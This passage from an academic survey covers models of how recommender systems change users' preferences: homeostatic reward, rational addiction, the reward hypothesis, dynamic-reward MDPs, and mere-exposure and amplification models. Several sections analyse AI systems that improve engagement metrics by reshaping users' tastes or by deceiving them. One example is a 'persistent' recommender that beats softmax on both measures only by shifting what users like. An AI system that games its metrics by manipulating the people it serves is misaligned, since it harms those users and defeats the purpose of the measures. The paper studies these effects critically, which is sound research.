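The animal can't control the first term, and the rest is a penalty for every later moment away from the set point. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, note a connection with reward shaping, which the formula makes explicit. An animal that enjoys relief from hunger and an animal that suffers from hunger itself would behave identically, because their rewards differ only by potential shaping and a positive scale factor. So even here, we can't tell from behaviour whether a meal is good because the relief is pleasant or because the hunger was unpleasant.

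The theory easily accommodates satiation with recipe videos if recent exposure to recipes takes the place of fullness. Alice can then tire of the videos and return to them without any change in r. But much of what a feed offers is novelty and social rewards, which Keramati and Gutkin say their theory doesn't yet cover because no known set point corresponds to them. They also assume that set points are fixed, and suggest that letting them change with experience could help explain drug addiction and obesity.

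Their account of overeating shows why a movable set point matters. They suppose that very tasty food brings a bonus T on top of any fall in drive. With a squared drive, the bonus has the same effect on behaviour as raising the set point by T/(2K) or making the animal underestimate its fullness by that amount. If T = 16 and K = 4, the animal may get extra pleasure from the food, have a set point of 12 instead of 10, or believe its fullness is 2 lower than it is. It eats the same amount in each case, but the extra food is clearly a mistake only in the last.

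### Stable tastes and consumption capital

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, apply a similar idea to tastes that seem to develop. The economist Alfred Marshall had observed that the more good music someone hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker reply that his taste can stay the same while he gets better at listening. In their model, what people want is not hours of music but music *appreciation* M, which they produce from listening time t_m and skill S_m, along with other things Z:

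U = U(M, Z), where M = M(t_m, S_m).

The skill is a form of *consumption capital* that grows with past appreciation and education, while U never changes. As the skill grows, the *shadow price* of appreciation (the listener's cost of producing one more unit) falls.

Suppose a listener gets one unit of appreciation from an hour of music as a novice and four units once she is experienced. Each unit then takes her fifteen minutes instead of an hour. If she now wants six times as much appreciation, her listening time will rise from an hour to an hour and a half, but if she wants only twice as much, it will fall to half an hour. Stigler and Becker therefore predict that people are more likely to spend more time on music as they gain experience if their demand for appreciation is *elastic*, meaning that it responds strongly to the time each unit takes.

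Heroin reverses the argument because each use reduces the capital that produces euphoria. Suppose an injection once gave four units of euphoria and now gives one. A user who used to take two injections for eight units now needs four injections to get just four units. He uses more heroin and gets less euphoria, though his tastes haven't changed. Stigler and Becker predict that this pattern occurs when demand is *inelastic*, so taxes should reduce addicts' use of harmfully addictive goods only a little.

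They treat advertising in the same way. An advertisement raises the amount of some commodity, such as prestige, that a buyer believes she gets from a product. That lowers the commodity's shadow price without changing her taste for it, even if the belief is false. By the same reasoning, Alice may watch more sport in April than in January only because she has learned the rules and knows the players, so an evening of sport now gives her more.

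Becker and Murphy (1988) extended this approach to addiction in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*. At any moment the user's utility is

u(t) = u[y(t), c(t), S(t)],

where c is consumption of the addictive good, y is consumption of everything else, and S is the capital built up by past use of c. The function u is fixed, and only its inputs change. According to Becker and Murphy, a strong addiction requires past consumption to have a large effect on present consumption, which can make a steady level of use unstable.

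For example, suppose S halves every month and then gains that month's consumption, and that near S = 4 a user's best plan is to consume c = 2 + 0.8(S − 4). If S is 4, he consumes 2 and S stays at 4. If a stressful month pushes S up to 5, he consumes 2.8 the next month and S rises to 5.3, then to about 5.7, and keeps rising. If S drops to 3, it keeps falling. Becker and Murphy's theory therefore implies that stress can start an addiction and that people end strong addictions by going "cold turkey". It also implies that addicts often binge, and that they respond more to permanent price changes than to temporary ones.

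Economists can test such a model against rivals. *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking* (1990) derived equations for cigarette demand under rational addiction, myopic addiction and no addiction, then estimated them on adults from an American health survey. The estimates supported treating smoking as addictive. But the philosopher Jon Elster objected to theories of rational addiction because many addicts are ambivalent and want more self-control, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they are carrying out their own best plan.

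Stigler and Becker wrote that their thesis that tastes are fixed can't be proved directly and that economists should judge it by how useful its explanations are. That is a reasonable standard for a theory of demand. But in *Prospects for the Elimination of Tastes from Economics and Ethics* (1985), the philosopher Alexander Rosenberg points out that economists need preferences both to explain choices and to judge which arrangements are acceptable. A fixed utility function may explain choices well and still be a poor guide for those judgments.

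### When a ranking of histories becomes a sum of rewards

Reinforcement learning theory offers a more general argument for a fixed function. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, that any goal can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out the conditions a goal must meet for this to hold.

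They describe a goal as a preference between *lotteries*, in which each possible history of observations and actions has some probability. They begin with the four classical conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory:

- **Completeness:** of any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
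- **Independence:** mixing A and B with the same third lottery, at the same odds, doesn't change which is preferred.
- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Together these conditions guarantee that there is a function u, defined on histories, whose expected value ranks the lotteries correctly. The reward for a step t after a history h can then simply be the utility that the step adds:

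r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h).

Over a whole life, the intermediate terms cancel, and the rewards add up to the utility of the complete history, apart from a constant. This method works for any ranking that meets the four conditions, however much the person changes. But calculating the reward may require perfect memory of everything that has happened, and Bowling and colleagues note that a real agent or observer may be unable to do this.

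A reward that depends only on the latest step requires a fifth condition, *temporal γ-indifference*. In terms of utility, adding the same step t in front of two histories A and B must multiply the difference between them by some number γ(t) between 0 and 1:

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)].

An earlier step can therefore make a later difference matter less, but it can't reverse it. Satiation breaks this rule. A user may prefer dinner to a walk but prefer the walk just after a huge lunch, and no γ(t) between 0 and 1 can represent both preferences. Including fullness in the description of each step solves this, because dinner on an empty stomach and dinner on a full one become different events. Bowling and colleagues recommend enlarging the state in a similar way for a goal that penalises risk.

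Wanting variety causes a related problem. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some environments have tasks that no reward function based only on the current state and action can express. Suppose Alice wants one recipe and one match each evening, in either order, and dislikes two of the same, but each item's reward depends only on whether it comes first or second. If both varied evenings score 10, the four rewards add up to 20. The two repetitive evenings use the same four rewards, so at least one of them must score 10 or more. If the state also records what she watched first, a reward function can express her preference.

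At its limit, this approach puts the entire history in the state. Carroll and colleagues (2024) prove that this always works for a process with a fixed end. Let U be any function that scores complete histories, including the person's inner state at every step. If the reward is zero at every step before the last, and the last reward is U of the whole history, then a policy is best for this reward exactly when it is best for U.

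So one fixed function can cover any user, provided someone has already decided how good each complete history is. Depending on the choice of U, a high score could go to a life in which the feed turns Alice into a sports fan or to one in which she goes on cooking. The proof holds for both choices, so we can't use it to decide between them.

Even the completeness condition may be too strong. It requires a person to prefer one of any two lives or consider them equally good, but someone might do neither when the lives are very different. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues more generally that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis can encode only goals for which all options can be compared and have a common measure.

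### A separate reward function for each inner state

Carroll and colleagues write the problem in a way that keeps the choice of U visible. A *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, or DR-MDP, has five parts:

- a set S of external states;
- a set Θ of *cognitive states* θ, meaning the person's possible inner states;
- a set A of actions available to the AI system;
- a transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probability of each next external state and cognitive state together;
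- a family of reward functions R_θ(s, a, s′), one for each θ in Θ.

The transition function allows the system's actions to change the person as well as her surroundings. The family of reward functions allows a person in one cognitive state to judge what happens to her in another. Each step in a DR-MDP therefore has one reward for every cognitive state, rather than the single reward it has in an ordinary MDP. Carroll and colleagues call a problem *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best under every R_θ the person might come to have.

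In the paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob currently wants the system never to show him such content, even if he becomes a believer. As a believer, he would want it always to show him the content, even if he stopped believing, so no policy satisfies both versions of Bob.

A natural objection is that θ could go into the state, as fullness did. The table shows the result of doing this for Bob and for someone at dinner. Each row gives the value of one event as judged from two cognitive states, and the dinner figures come from the homeostatic example above.

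| Event | First judgement | Second judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Dinner at fullness 2 | 48 (when hungry) | 48 (when full) |
| Dinner at fullness 10 | −16 (when hungry) | −16 (when full) |
| Conspiracy content shown to Bob as a non-believer | −100 (as a non-believer) | 100 (as a believer) |
| Conspiracy content shown to Bob as a believer | −100 (as a non-believer) | 100 (as a believer) |

Once the description of each event includes how full the diner is, she gives the same answer whether she is hungry or full, so a single function covers both states without overruling her in either. People sometimes shop badly when hungry, but they can usually see afterwards that it was a mistake. Bob's two selves still disagree about both events, even with fuller descriptions of them. A function r(s, θ, a) assigns only one number to each combination of s, θ and a, so somebody has to choose which self's judgement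 to use.

Carroll and colleagues consider two ways to understand the proposal to put θ in the state. It might mean that each step should always be evaluated according to the person's current cognitive state. This rule, which they call *real-time reward*, would use −100 from the third row of the table and 100 from the last. It gives a definite answer, but it is a substantive choice about what counts as serving Bob, and it can give a system an incentive to change him. It is also somewhat arbitrary, because Bob starts the step that converts him as a non-believer and ends it as a believer, and the rule ignores his judgement as a believer. Alternatively, the proposal might leave open whose judgement to use, in which case it only restates the same problem in different notation.

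Carroll and colleagues think it reasonable not to count changes in θ that reflect satiation or new beliefs as changes in the reward function, but add that separating these from changes in preferences is hard and requires value judgements. If a system treats beliefs as part of the state, its designer has to decide whether to evaluate outcomes by what the user believes or by what is true. If the designer chooses the user's beliefs, the system might score well by deceiving her. The same question arises in Stigler and Becker's advertising model, where a false claim lowers the shadow price as effectively as a true one.

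### Can anything about the user rank her inner states?

Suppose Alice, as someone who loves cooking, values a recipe video at 2 and a match at 0. As a sports fan, she would value a recipe video at 1 and a match at 3. If the feed always shows her favourite, she gets 2 an evening as a cook and 3 as a fan, so a system maximising the total would turn her into a fan. Now add 2 to the value of everything she might do while she is a cook, including closing the app. Her choices stay the same, because they depend only on the differences in value between her options. But she now gets 4 an evening as a cook and 3 as a fan, so the same system would leave her as a cook.

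The extra 2 would make no difference to any decision if Alice's tastes never changed, but if the recommender can change them, the extra 2 determines which tastes it should give her. Her clicks can't show which figures are right unless she chooses some of what she watches with her later enjoyment in mind.

A fixed utility could score hunger by how far the body is from its set point. Being near that point helps an animal survive, and physiologists can measure the distance without relying on the animal to report it. Nobody has found a comparable measure for whether it is better to love sport or cooking.

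Alice's own plans are another possible source of evidence. She might take up sport deliberately because she expects to enjoy it, as people do with opera or running. Stigler and Becker offer a test for telling good habits from bad ones. In their theory, a strong response to price suggests a beneficial addiction and a weak response a harmful one. But the test assumes that she measures appreciation on the same scale before and after the change, and someone who believes that tastes really change would reject that assumption. A deliberate plan is better evidence, although it shows only how she ranked the two lives before she changed.

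Some philosophers would appeal instead to what Alice would want under ideal conditions. *Ideal observer theory* holds that we should evaluate things as a fully informed, impartial and calm person would. Carroll and colleagues object that nobody can be in such a state, and that one version of the theory requires the observer to be omniscient. If they are right, nobody can collect the ideal observer's ratings, but there could still be a fact about what those ratings would be. Even then, an idealised cook and an idealised sports fan might disagree.

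Carroll and colleagues doubt that there is always a single correct U, citing Derek Parfit and others, but their own argument is more limited. They describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want to now, but once she felt energetic, she would approve of being nudged even when she was tired. With the names removed, her DR-MDP is identical to Bob's. Yet many people think that the trainer should nudge Diana and that the system should leave Bob alone. If they are right, no general rule based only on the states, transitions and rewards can give the correct answer in both cases.

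A defender of fixed utility can reply that the two descriptions are identical only because they leave out relevant facts, such as whether the system misled Bob and whether Diana had once asked for help with exercise. A richer state would distinguish the two cases. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this, but think it would be very hard in practice to represent everything relevant and find out what people think about all of it. Their example leaves open whether Diana has one true utility function, but it shows that a system couldn't find such a function just by learning how she judges each step when tired and when energetic.

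## How have researchers modelled preference change under recommendation?

Homeostatic and rational-addiction models keep the utility function fixed and vary its inputs, but researchers who study recommenders usually let the tastes themselves change. They start from the linear model, u·x, and add a rule that updates the user's tastes from uₜ in one round to uₜ₊₁ in the next.

Researchers disagree about the rule by which preferences change under recommendation. We can check a candidate rule against findings from psychology and work out what it predicts under two extreme recommenders. A *greedy* recommender always shows the item it estimates the user will value most, and a *random* one is equally likely to show any item.

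### Growing used to things

People tend to like things more the more often they meet them. Psychologists call this the *mere-exposure effect*, and *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* expresses it as

uₜ₊₁ − uₜ = γ(xₜ − uₜ),

where xₜ is the item the system shows in round t. The symbol γ, a discount factor in earlier formulas, is now a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast tastes change. Each exposure moves the user's tastes the same fraction of the way towards the item, whether or not she liked it.

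Suppose Alice's taste for sport is a single number that starts at −1, every sports clip sits at +1, and γ is 0.1. The first clip takes her to −0.8 and the second to −0.62. After t clips her taste is

1 − 2(0.9ᵗ).

Her taste is −0.06 after six clips and 0.04 after seven, so it turns positive even though she disliked each of the seven as she watched it. After thirty clips it is 0.92.

Laboratory support for the effect is decent. In one experiment that the paper reviews, people rated the proportions of unfamiliar products, and each extra exposure raised their ratings by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. When the exposure drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was, the gain fell to 0.03 points, so γ probably depends on the circumstances as well as the person. Much of the other research uses stimuli that are meaningless to the participants, such as Japanese characters they can't read,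 and these are very different from a video feed.

The paper also simulates users who follow the rule, with 1,000 items and a recommender that estimates their tastes from noisy ratings. The greedy recommender eventually shows one item repeatedly, and the user's tastes converge on it. Under the random recommender, the user's tastes hover around the average of all the items. The patterns stay much the same when the recommender knows the user's tastes perfectly, so estimation errors don't explain them.

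Real systems fall somewhere between these extremes. A *softmax* recommender shows each item with probability proportional to exp(β × predicted value), which is random at β = 0 and close to greedy when β is large. Suppose the only items are sport at +1 and cooking at −1, and the system knows Alice's taste u exactly. The average item it shows her is then tanh(βu), so her taste moves on average by

γ[tanh(βu) − u].

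At β = 0.5, this always pulls the user back towards 0. At β = 2, the recommender relies more heavily on its best guess, so a user who starts at 0.1 tends to end up near 0.96 and one who starts at −0.1 near −0.96, even though their tastes were almost the same at first.

In *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025) analyse a recommender that uses a *bandit* algorithm, which updates its estimates after every response. The algorithm is built on the false assumption that tastes are fixed, when the users in fact follow the mere-exposure rule. They replace the random sequence of recommendations with a differential equation for its average course, and use it to work out the long-run behaviour of the system and its users together.

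They find that an algorithm that explores less can polarise users' preferences. Under certain conditions, the system also learns users' preferences correctly despite its mistaken assumption. However, these are the preferences users have by then, so an accurate final estimate doesn't show that the system found the tastes they arrived with.

If people regularly stopped liking songs they had heard too often, this would be evidence against mere exposure as a complete account. The simulations also yield the less obvious prediction that, under a softmax recommender, a user's ratings should stay fairly constant even while the content changes.

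### Surprise and the return to a baseline

*Operant conditioning* is the tendency to repeat what has turned out well and avoid what has turned out badly. To apply it to tastes, the same paper lets them respond to surprise:

uₜ₊₁ − uₜ = γ|sₜ| [sgn(sₜ)xₜ − uₜ], with sₜ = arctan(rₜ − r̄ₜ).

Here rₜ is the user's rating of the current item, and r̄ₜ is an average of her earlier ratings that gives recent ones more weight. A good surprise moves her towards the item, and a bad one moves her towards its opposite, −xₜ. The paper prints the difference as r̄ₜ − rₜ, which would make people like whatever disappoints them. The order above matches its explanation in words. (It also states that the arctangent runs from −1 to 1, when the limits are about ±1.57, but this matters little if γ is small.)

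Suppose Alice has come to expect sports clips worth −1 to her, and then sees one worth −0.5. The surprise is about 0.46, and her taste for sports clips moves from −1 to −0.91. If she has instead been watching recipes she rates at 1, the same clip disappoints her and her taste stays at −1. A clip's effect on her taste therefore depends on what the feed showed her before it.

Under a greedy recommender, this rule produces cycles. An item pleasantly surprises the user, so she likes it more, and the system shows it again. Her expectations eventually catch up with her ratings. Then one slightly disappointing round pulls her towards the opposite of what she likes, and because that opposite is so far from her current preferences, even a small surprise moves her a lot. Her ratings now fall faster than her expectations, so each round disappoints her, until she has almost no preferences left. Eventually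 she expects so little that something else surprises her, and the cycle restarts. The swings become smaller as the recommender becomes more random.

The paper found no evidence of such cycles in the psychology it reviewed, so their absence from real ratings would be a good reason to reject this version of the rule. The argument for this version also has a gap, because research on conditioning deals with behaviour, much of it in animals. The paper acknowledges that extending this research to tastes requires an extra assumption.

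*Hedonic adaptation* is the tendency of happiness to return to its usual level after good or bad events. The corresponding rule is a drift towards a fixed baseline b:

uₜ₊₁ − uₜ = γ(b − uₜ).

The recommended item doesn't appear in the update rule for pure adaptation, so greedy and random recommenders have the same effect on preferences. If Alice starts at her baseline of −1, her preference for sport stays there however much sport she watches. If mere exposure to twenty clips had already raised it to 0.76, seven rounds of pure adaptation would bring it back down to −0.16.

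In one of the studies behind this rule, listeners' enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute in. The drop is large, but it happened within a minute and could just as well be satiation. Lasting differences between people with the same baseline but different feeds would count against the rule in its pure form.

The rules can also work together. If Alice follows mere exposure with γ = 0.1 and adapts towards −1 at a tenth of that speed, endless sports clips move her preference to about 0.82 instead of 1. In the paper's simulations, too, a weak pull towards a baseline limits how far recommendations shift people's preferences but doesn't prevent the shift. The paper also proves that no mixture of the three rules can make preferences grow without limit, as long as their combined speed is not too high.

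### Better metrics from moving the user

For users with fixed tastes, no other recommender can beat the softmax recommender on either engagement or diversity without doing worse on the other. The paper measures engagement as the average rating and diversity as the entropy of the items consumed, which is highest when consumption is spread evenly.

The paper then builds a "persistent" recommender that beats it. This recommender works like softmax but considers only items that lie in the direction its estimate of the user's tastes last moved. If that estimate has just shifted a little towards sport, the recommender removes every item that points the other way. Under mere exposure, this keeps the user's tastes moving in circles around the space of items.

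The persistent recommender does worse than softmax when users' tastes are fixed, but better on both engagement and diversity under mere exposure at γ = 0.1. A company that judged its algorithm by these two measures would therefore adopt it. Users consume a wide variety of items and rate them highly because the system keeps changing what they like to match what it shows next.

The example uses simulated users with only two-dimensional tastes, so we can't infer from it how often real systems behave this way. But it shows that a system can change its users' preferences even when it has a diversity target as well as an engagement target.

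### Liking more of what one likes

Under mere exposure, Alice warms to sport even though she dislikes it. *Biased assimilation* predicts the reverse: people move towards content they already agree with and away from content they don't. The idea comes from research on political opinions, and *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* applies it to recommenders. It gives every taste and item vector a length of 1, updates the user's tastes to

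uₜ + η(uₜ·xₜ)xₜ,

and rescales the result to length 1. The positive number η is again a speed. If uₜ·xₜ is positive, the item attracts the user, and if it is negative, the item repels her.

If a system shows the same item repeatedly, each showing divides the tangent of the angle between the user's tastes and the item by 1 + η. For a user who dislikes the item, the same is true of the angle to the item's opposite. With η = 0.1, twenty showings move a user's valuation of the item from 0.2 to 0.81, or from −0.2 to −0.81.

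This makes maximising ratings almost trivial. Measure a recommender by its *regret*, the total amount by which the user's ratings fall short of the highest possible rating, 1. If the system shows one item for ever and the user likes it at all to begin with, its regret is at most

[(1 + η)² / (η² + 2η)] × [1/(u₀·x)² − 1].

With η = 0.1, that is about 1.4 for an excellent match (u₀·x = 0.9) and about 17 for a mediocre one (0.5). Neither figure grows with time, so over thousands of rounds the difference hardly matters. The platform only has to find something the user doesn't dislike. If it has two items that point in sufficiently different directions, it can show one for a while, add up the noisy ratings and switch if the total is negative. The expected loss from this test grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

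So a platform could get near-perfect ratings without learning much about its users. It would also make them more alike, because tastes that start near an item all move to that item. The paper calls this *mode collapse*. Earlier work on the same rule found that without personalisation, when everyone sees the same randomly chosen content, a population almost surely splits into two opposite camps instead.

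Boredom is evidence against the rule, because in this model a user never tires of an item she likes. Mere-exposure experiments are also evidence against it, at least where people come to like things they initially disliked.

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, find a similar self-reinforcing process in matrix factorisation. Their system gives each item a score s = u·x, where u is its current estimate of the user's tastes, and predicts that she will like the item with probability σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Her true probability is more extreme:

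σ(s) + γ·a(s)·r(s), with r(s) ≈ 2.33·s·exp(−s²).

The factor a(s) is 1 − σ(s) for positive scores and σ(s) for negative ones, which keeps the total between 0 and 1. Suppose γ = 0.5. For an item with a score of 0.5, the system predicts that she will like it 62% of the time, but she likes it 79% of the time. For a score of −0.5, it predicts 38%, but she likes it 21% of the time. The system raises the first score and lowers the second, and a new gap between the predicted and actual rates appears at each new score. The gap is small for items she feels strongly about. At a score of 2, it is only half a percentage point.

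Kalimeris and colleagues prove that if the items cover every dimension of taste, the only equilibrium is u = 0, where the user is indifferent to everything. From any other starting point, the length of u increases at every step. The proof requires only that the recommender has some chance of showing each item, so even a nearly random recommender amplifies preferences. In their simulations, some of which start from real film and song ratings, the chance that a user likes an item moves towards 1 or 0. Simulated users who initially lean towards problematic content see more and more of it, even when it makes up just 0.1% of the catalogue.

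*Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* raises the serious objection that this set-up may get the causes wrong, because it makes the user's true tastes depend directly on the system's *estimate* of them. If an engineer changed the estimate but left the feed as it was, the user's tastes would still change in the model.

Kalimeris and colleagues also report a three-week experiment at Facebook, with 37,000 users in each group. They selected users for whom borderline nudity made up more than a quarter of the videos they saw in a week. For the treatment group, they divided the scores of such videos by ten. These users saw less of this material and interacted with content up to 2% more. This is evidence that the feed had been showing them too much of it, but the experiment doesn't test whether preferences drift, because a fixed dislike of such videos would have produced the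 same result.

### Keeping tastes still

If recommenders can so easily make people like what they see, a more interesting goal is to avoid changing people's preferences. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* therefore replaces the user's rating with uₜ·u₀, which measures how close her tastes at time t are to her initial tastes. Always showing the item closest to u₀ fails because it gradually shifts her tastes from u₀ to that item, and regret grows in proportion to time.

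A random mixture can do much better. Suppose two items lie 30° from Alice's tastes, one on each side, and the system shows each half of the time. Each showing pulls her tastes to one side, but on average the sideways pulls cancel. The showings also reinforce her original direction with a strength of cos² 30° = 0.75, compared with 0.25 at right angles to it, so if her tastes drift, the mixture tends to bring them back. If the items instead lie 60° to either side, the strengths are 0.25 along her original direction and 0.75 at right angles to it, and the mixture moves her tastes further from where they began.

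In general, the system needs probabilities αᵢ for which u₀ is the dominant eigenvector of

Σᵢ αᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ,

meaning the direction that the mixture reinforces most. The paper shows how to check whether such probabilities exist and how to compute them. Roughly, there must be items on all sides of the user's tastes, and they must be close enough. Her sensitivity must also decline over time, or her tastes will keep jumping about. Under these and some further technical conditions, the regret is very likely to grow only logarithmically.

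To do this, the system has to know the user's initial tastes, u₀, but each rating it collects reflects tastes that previous recommendations have already changed. The paper proves that a set of ratings can still determine u₀ locally, meaning that no *nearby* starting point would have produced the same ratings. This holds if the items shown span the whole feature space.

An example shows why variety helps. If Alice's tastes for sport and cooking are the two coordinates of u₀, a rating of 0.6 for sport fits both (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). A single cooking clip would distinguish the two, but more sports clips never would, because under this rule users with either set of tastes would keep rating sports clips identically. But the proof assumes that the system knows the rule of change and its speed, and that the ratings contain no noise. The paper leaves noisy ratings for future work.

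### Choosing from a menu

So far, a user's tastes have changed because of what the system showed her. Agarwal and Brown (2022), in *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences*, instead let them depend on what she picks. In each round, the recommender offers a menu of k items out of n. The user's memory m records the share of her past choices that went to each item, and a function fᵢ(m) turns this memory into a score for item i. She then picks item i from menu K with probability

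fᵢ(m) / Σⱼ fⱼ(m),

where the sum runs over the items in K.

Suppose Alice has picked recipes 90% of the time and sport 10%, and each item's score is 0.1 + 0.9 × its share of her past choices. Recipes then score 0.91, sport 0.19 and documentaries, which she has never chosen, 0.1. She picks sport 17% of the time when the menu is sport and recipes, but 66% of the time when it is sport and documentaries. Each time she picks sport, its share and score rise, so the platform can build up her taste for sport by leaving recipes off the menu.

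The platform can't steer a user anywhere it likes, because some histories are hard to reverse. After 10,000 choices, a hundred more can change an item's share of the user's history by only about one percentage point. Agarwal and Brown prove that no algorithm can guarantee to keep up with the best fixed distribution over menus, even if it knows the user's scoring functions exactly. To do well later, the platform may have to commit early to a course it can't undo.

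Learning the scoring functions can also take a very long time. To learn how Alice would choose if a genre new to her made up half of everything she had ever watched, the platform would have to double the length of her history. Testing a second new genre would double it again, and after twenty genres a history of one choice would have grown to more than a million. Agarwal and Brown prove a general version of this result, which holds even if the recommender can force her choices and observe her scores directly.

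They avoid the problem by assuming that her behaviour near one balanced history reveals how she would behave after any other. This holds if, for example, her scores are polynomials of limited degree. They also compare the recommender only with mixes of choices that it could bring about from every history. Under these assumptions, their algorithm's regret over T rounds grows roughly as T^(3/4). Its average regret per round shrinks as T^(−1/4), so a guarantee ten times tighter takes about ten thousand times as many rounds.

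The achievable mixes include, approximately, all the sufficiently diverse ones. Agarwal and Brown see this as an argument for diverse recommendations, since a platform that avoids rabbit holes won't have to draw its users back out of them. The argument is based on the platform's interests, because the reward in their model goes to the platform.

In the follow-up, *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences*, Agarwal and Brown (2024) account for forgetting by giving recent choices more weight. If each choice loses 1% of its weight every round, a hundred sports picks in a row raise sport from nothing to about 63% of Alice's memory, however long she had watched recipes before.

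Forgetting makes her much easier to steer. Agarwal and Brown assume that each item's score stays within a fixed factor of its share in memory plus a small minimum, as in Alice's case. If that minimum is small enough, the platform can in time lead her to almost any mix of choices, including nearly always picking whatever benefits the platform most. Their guarantee is weaker when her memory is very long, because it is hard to change, or very short, because it changes before the platform can measure its effects.

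Without an assumption of this kind, standard assumptions in computer science imply that no efficient algorithm can come close to finding the most rewarding mix that sustains itself, even with a complete description of how the user's preferences work.

The general framework is difficult to refute because changing the scoring function can make it fit many observations, but parts of it are testable. Adding a documentary to the menu should not change the relative odds of Alice picking recipes or sport. Items that she sees and ignores should have no effect on her. The earlier version also implies that the order of her past choices makes no difference.

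### Preferences that people choose

In all these models, tastes change without the user deciding anything. The economist B. Douglas Bernheim and his co-authors proposed an alternative in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (2021), and Carroll and colleagues adopted it for simulated users of a recommender. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* describes the users in their version as choosing more convenient next preferences, meaning ones they expect to bring them higher value.

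Suppose Alice expects her feed to be 80% sport (+1) and 20% cooking (−1). She would get an average of −0.6 per item with a taste of −1 and 0.6 with a taste of +1, so she would be better off if she came to prefer sport. The theory also accounts for conformism and for sour grapes, where people stop liking what they can't have.

If Alice expects a greedy recommender to keep showing her the same things, she should adapt to them, which from outside would look like mere exposure. But in this theory her tastes respond to the feed she *expects*, so announcing a change to the feed should begin to shift them before she sees any new content. If announcements never had this effect, that would be strong evidence against the theory as an account of recommendation. The theory also requires her to compare how good her life would be with each set of tastes, and her clicks alone don't provide a scale for that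 comparison.

*Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* criticizes Carroll and colleagues for not discussing whether people actually do this when they use a recommender. The criticism is fair, but it also applies to most of the other models.

### Comparing the models

| Model | Under a greedy recommender | Under a random recommender | What would count against it | Use of data in the recommender papers |
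|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mere exposure | Tastes converge on one item | Tastes hover around the average item | People cooling towards familiar items | Simulated users only |
| Operant conditioning | Enthusiasm and boredom alternate | Smaller swings | No such cycles in real ratings | Simulated users only |
| Hedonic adaptation | Tastes return to the baseline | The same | Lasting effects of different feeds | Simulated users only |
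| Biased assimilation | Tastes converge on a nearby item | Users who see the same content split into two camps | Boredom, or growing to like disliked items | Theorems and simulations |
| Preference amplification | Likes and dislikes grow more extreme | The same | Stable ratings despite repeated exposure | Real ratings as starting points; drift rule not fitted |
| Menu choice with memory | Depends on the scores; familiar items can take over | Depends on the scores | Ignored items or other menu items affecting relative odds | Theorems |
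| Chosen preferences | Tastes adapt to the expected feed | Little reason to favour one taste | Expectations having no effect | Carroll and colleagues' simulated users |

None of the recommender papers in the table fits its rule of preference change to real users' histories. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* includes such a test as the last step of its method but states that it did not carry it out. Mere exposure and hedonic adaptation should be the easiest to fit, because both rules are linear and standard methods exist for estimating linear systems. However, platforms often estimate item features from users' ratings, and those features may also be biased if the users' tastes were changing at the time.

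A good fit wouldn't show that preferences change, either. The paper points out that a 2021 model of music listening uses an update with the same form as mere exposure, but presents it as a moving average of what someone has recently played. Such an average could predict tomorrow's listening very well for a person whose tastes never change, if she is in the mood for jazz this week.

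## What becomes unidentifiable when recommendations change the user's state?

A platform that wants to know how its feed affects Alice has to find out whether the clips it showed her changed her later choices, why, and whether she is better off as a result. Randomised experiments can show whether the clips changed her choices. Finding out why takes carefully timed experiments and some assumptions about how people learn and tire of things. It may be impossible to tell from her choices whether she is better off, however many the platform records.

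### Lasting differences and the effects of past choices

People who have been out of work are more likely than others to be out of work again later. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, gives two explanations for patterns like this. Being out of work may change people in ways that make it more likely to happen again, which he calls *true state dependence*. Or people may differ in lasting ways that nobody has measured, and past unemployment only indicates who was always at greater risk. He calls this *spurious state dependence*.

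The same problem arises with clicks. Suppose half of a platform's users are sports fans who have an 80% chance of clicking on a sports clip each week, the other half have a 20% chance, and these chances never change. Of those who click in week one, 80% are fans, so 68% click again in week two (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Of those who don't click in week one, 32% click in week two. In a second population, everyone starts with a 50% chance of clicking. A click in week one raises a user's chance of clicking in week two to 68%, and a skip lowers it to 32%. Both populations produce the same data for the first two weeks, although past clicks affect later ones only in the second.

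A third week of data distinguishes the two populations. Among users with fixed tastes who clicked exactly once in the first two weeks, half click in week three, whether their earlier click came in week one or week two. In the other population, 68% of these users click in week three if their earlier click came in week two, and 32% if it came in week one.

Dano, Honoré and Weidner (2026), in *Dynamic Panel Multinomial Logit Models*, generalise this idea to estimate the effect of past choices. In their logit model, people have their own lasting tastes, and each person's last choice can affect the next. Shuffling the order of someone's choices doesn't change the total contribution of their lasting tastes, so they can cancel out those tastes, without measuring them, by comparing shuffled and unshuffled versions of the model. The method needs a starting choice and at least three more from each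 person. They apply it to households' soft drink purchases.

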